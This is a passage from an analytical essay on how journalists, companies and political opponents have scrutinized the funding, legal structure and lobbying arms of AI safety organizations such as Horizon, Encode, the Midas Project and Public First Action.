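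The courts gave OpenAI only part of the discovery it wanted. On August 29, 2025, a magistrate judge ruled that its inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, and into any role Meta had played in it, would have to wait (Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena on October 2. Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk doesn't fund it, and had heard nothing more by October 10. Every insurer that Johnston of the Midas Project approached for legal coverage turned him down, at least one of them because of the dispute.

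In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict didn't settle who had funded OpenAI's critics.

A research charity with an advocacy arm would probably find such a subpoena harder to answer than the Midas Project did. If an analyst used one email account for both organizations and a company demanded the charity's messages about a bill, the lawyers would have to search through the arm's lobbying correspondence to find them. Separate accounts would help, though tax law requires only separate financial records.

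### Public First Action's donors

Criticism of political money in AI safety also comes from people who sympathize with the cause. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and one of its leaders is Carson, the co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave it $20 million. The group funds three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one for Democrats and one for Republicans.

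Super PACs must name their donors, but when a 501(c)(4) group gives to one, the public sees only the group's name, not the names of its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* used the conditions on Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action to show how much money had arrived that way. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whose names are secret. Even so, Anthropic's money could pay for the group's staff and events, leaving more of the other donors' money for the super PACs.

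Six people, including two Anthropic researchers, had given directly to the super PACs, so their names were public. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000. He told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) group to keep other donors' names private "seems pretty standard". Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. A spokesman said the group was amplifying the public's call for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were "trying to buy". Transformer criticized the secrecy because the group's website lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue.

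Transformer shares donors with AI safety groups, so its criticism is hard to attribute to hostility. But that criticism concerned election money, and Transformer accepted that a 501(c)(4) group doing only educational work has less need to name its donors. The article did not mention ARI or its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), though Carson links them to Public First Action. A well-informed writer therefore examined the political group closely without criticizing CRI's analysts. This is mildly encouraging for CRI, although an article on campaign finance had no particular reason to discuss a think tank.

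Other coverage of Public First Action was friendlier. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner, covered the group's effort to win conservative support for AI safeguards. The word "watchdog" in the headline made the group sound like a consumer protection body, although it is openly political. Two months later, the same newspaper was less flattering about groups that warn of AI's dangers, putting "independent" in quotation marks.

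### Do the attacks follow legal structure?

Few of these critics relied on an organization's legal form, and none relied on a charity's link to a lobbying arm.

| Target | Critic | Main evidence | Role of lobbying or legal form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon | Politico and the Washington Examiner | Donors, staff placements, ideology, business ties | None, and Horizon has no arm |
| Humans First | Washington Examiner | Origins and early donor | Lobbyists hired by the wider movement |
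| METR | Foundation for Freedom Online | Chief executive's views, partners | None |
| Encode | OpenAI | Possible funding from Musk or competitors | Demands for messages about SB 53 |
| Midas Project | OpenAI | Possible funding from Musk or competitors | None |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | OpenAI | Alleged ties to Musk | Alleged breaches of lobbying law |
| Public First Action | Transformer | Secret donors behind election spending | Central, since the legal form hides the donors |

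Horizon is the most useful case here because it drew two long investigations without having a lobbying arm. If reporters attacked CRI, the attack alone wouldn't show that ARI had caused it. CRI, like Horizon, has money from Coefficient Giving, and that funding was enough to bring Horizon under investigation.

The evidence also doesn't show that an arm does no harm, because critics choose prominent targets and nobody has counted the groups they leave alone. Suppose there were 5 pairs and 50 groups without an arm, and critics attacked 2 of the pairs and 10 of the others. Most of the targets would have no arm, yet critics would have attacked 40% of the pairs and only 20% of the other groups. A fair comparison would also have to allow for size and funding, since a group that can afford two organizations is probably more visible to begin with.

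The closest thing to a count is *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* by Johnston (2026), whose own group was one of OpenAI's targets. He collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. None of these four concerns charities and their lobbying arms. But he found the posts with keyword searches, which can easily miss arguments he wasn't looking for.

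Every line of attack on the groups surged after September 8, 2026, when an Anthropic employee's public resignation went viral and lawmakers began to call for regulation. The groups had not changed their legal structure that week, but they had become more influential, which gave opponents a stronger reason to attack them. Johnston attributes much of the surge to accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, though he also found active critics with no known ties to any of them.

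Companies can face the same accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). As a company, Anthropic may lobby as much as it likes, so the charge was about its motives.

### How reporters describe the industry's groups

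Reporters often also ask who funds the groups on the industry's side. Transformer reported that the backers of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation, include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It credited the network with naming all its super PAC donors, which Public First Action had not done, but said that the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, almost certainly has undisclosed donors. It also reported that the AI company Perplexity, which may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, had given $100,000 through a separate entity.

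Pigman's article for the news agency AFP, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, treats both camps alike, identifying each political group by the company behind it. It presents Anthropic's donation as a gift to a group that competes with one backed by OpenAI. Reporters also connect charities to companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes doubts about the foundation's independence because of its close ties to OpenAI's business.

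Reporters don't always mention a group's funders or related organizations. In the passage that Pixel Envy quotes, the New York Post cites Nathan Leamer on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" and gives his title at Build American AI, but doesn't name the group's funders. Safety groups also benefit from such omissions. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a Future of Life Institute spokesman about the growing alliance against AI companies, it called the institute an "AI safety nonprofit", which is accurate but leaves out the institute's 501(c)(4) group.

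### Officials who use the experts anyway

Congressional offices seem much less troubled by these connections than reporters are. When Politico asked about the Horizon fellows, the House Science Committee said its fellow worked under its policy staff's direction, and Senator Martin Heinrich's office said it benefited from fellows' expertise. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Two years later, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, which is not an ally of effective altruism, had also recruited Horizon fellows.

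But an office that accepts a fellow gets a free expert whose work it can supervise, and it might still distrust a report from the organization that paid her. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, is a better example of an official who relied on the analysis itself. In September 2023 he said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The testimony came from RAND, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy, and Romney evidently took it as expert advice. But he spoke before Politico's article appeared, so he may not have known about the grants, and RAND had no advocacy arm for him to overlook.

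There is very little evidence either way about the actual pairs. It is hard to find an official who has cited a study by CRI or the Center for AI Safety while knowing about its lobbying arm, or one who has rejected a study because of the arm. Politico came close to the first case when it described the Center without mentioning the Action Fund, but it was looking at the Center's donor, not relying on its research.

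Opponents and investigative reporters disregard separate incorporation when they think one donor funds several groups. Congressional offices can accept such connections when they need expertise. No comparable reporting covers federal agencies, and none of these articles includes ordinary readers' views of a charity with a lobbying arm. Nor has anyone published evidence on whether the aides who meet ARI's lobbyists know that CRI exists.
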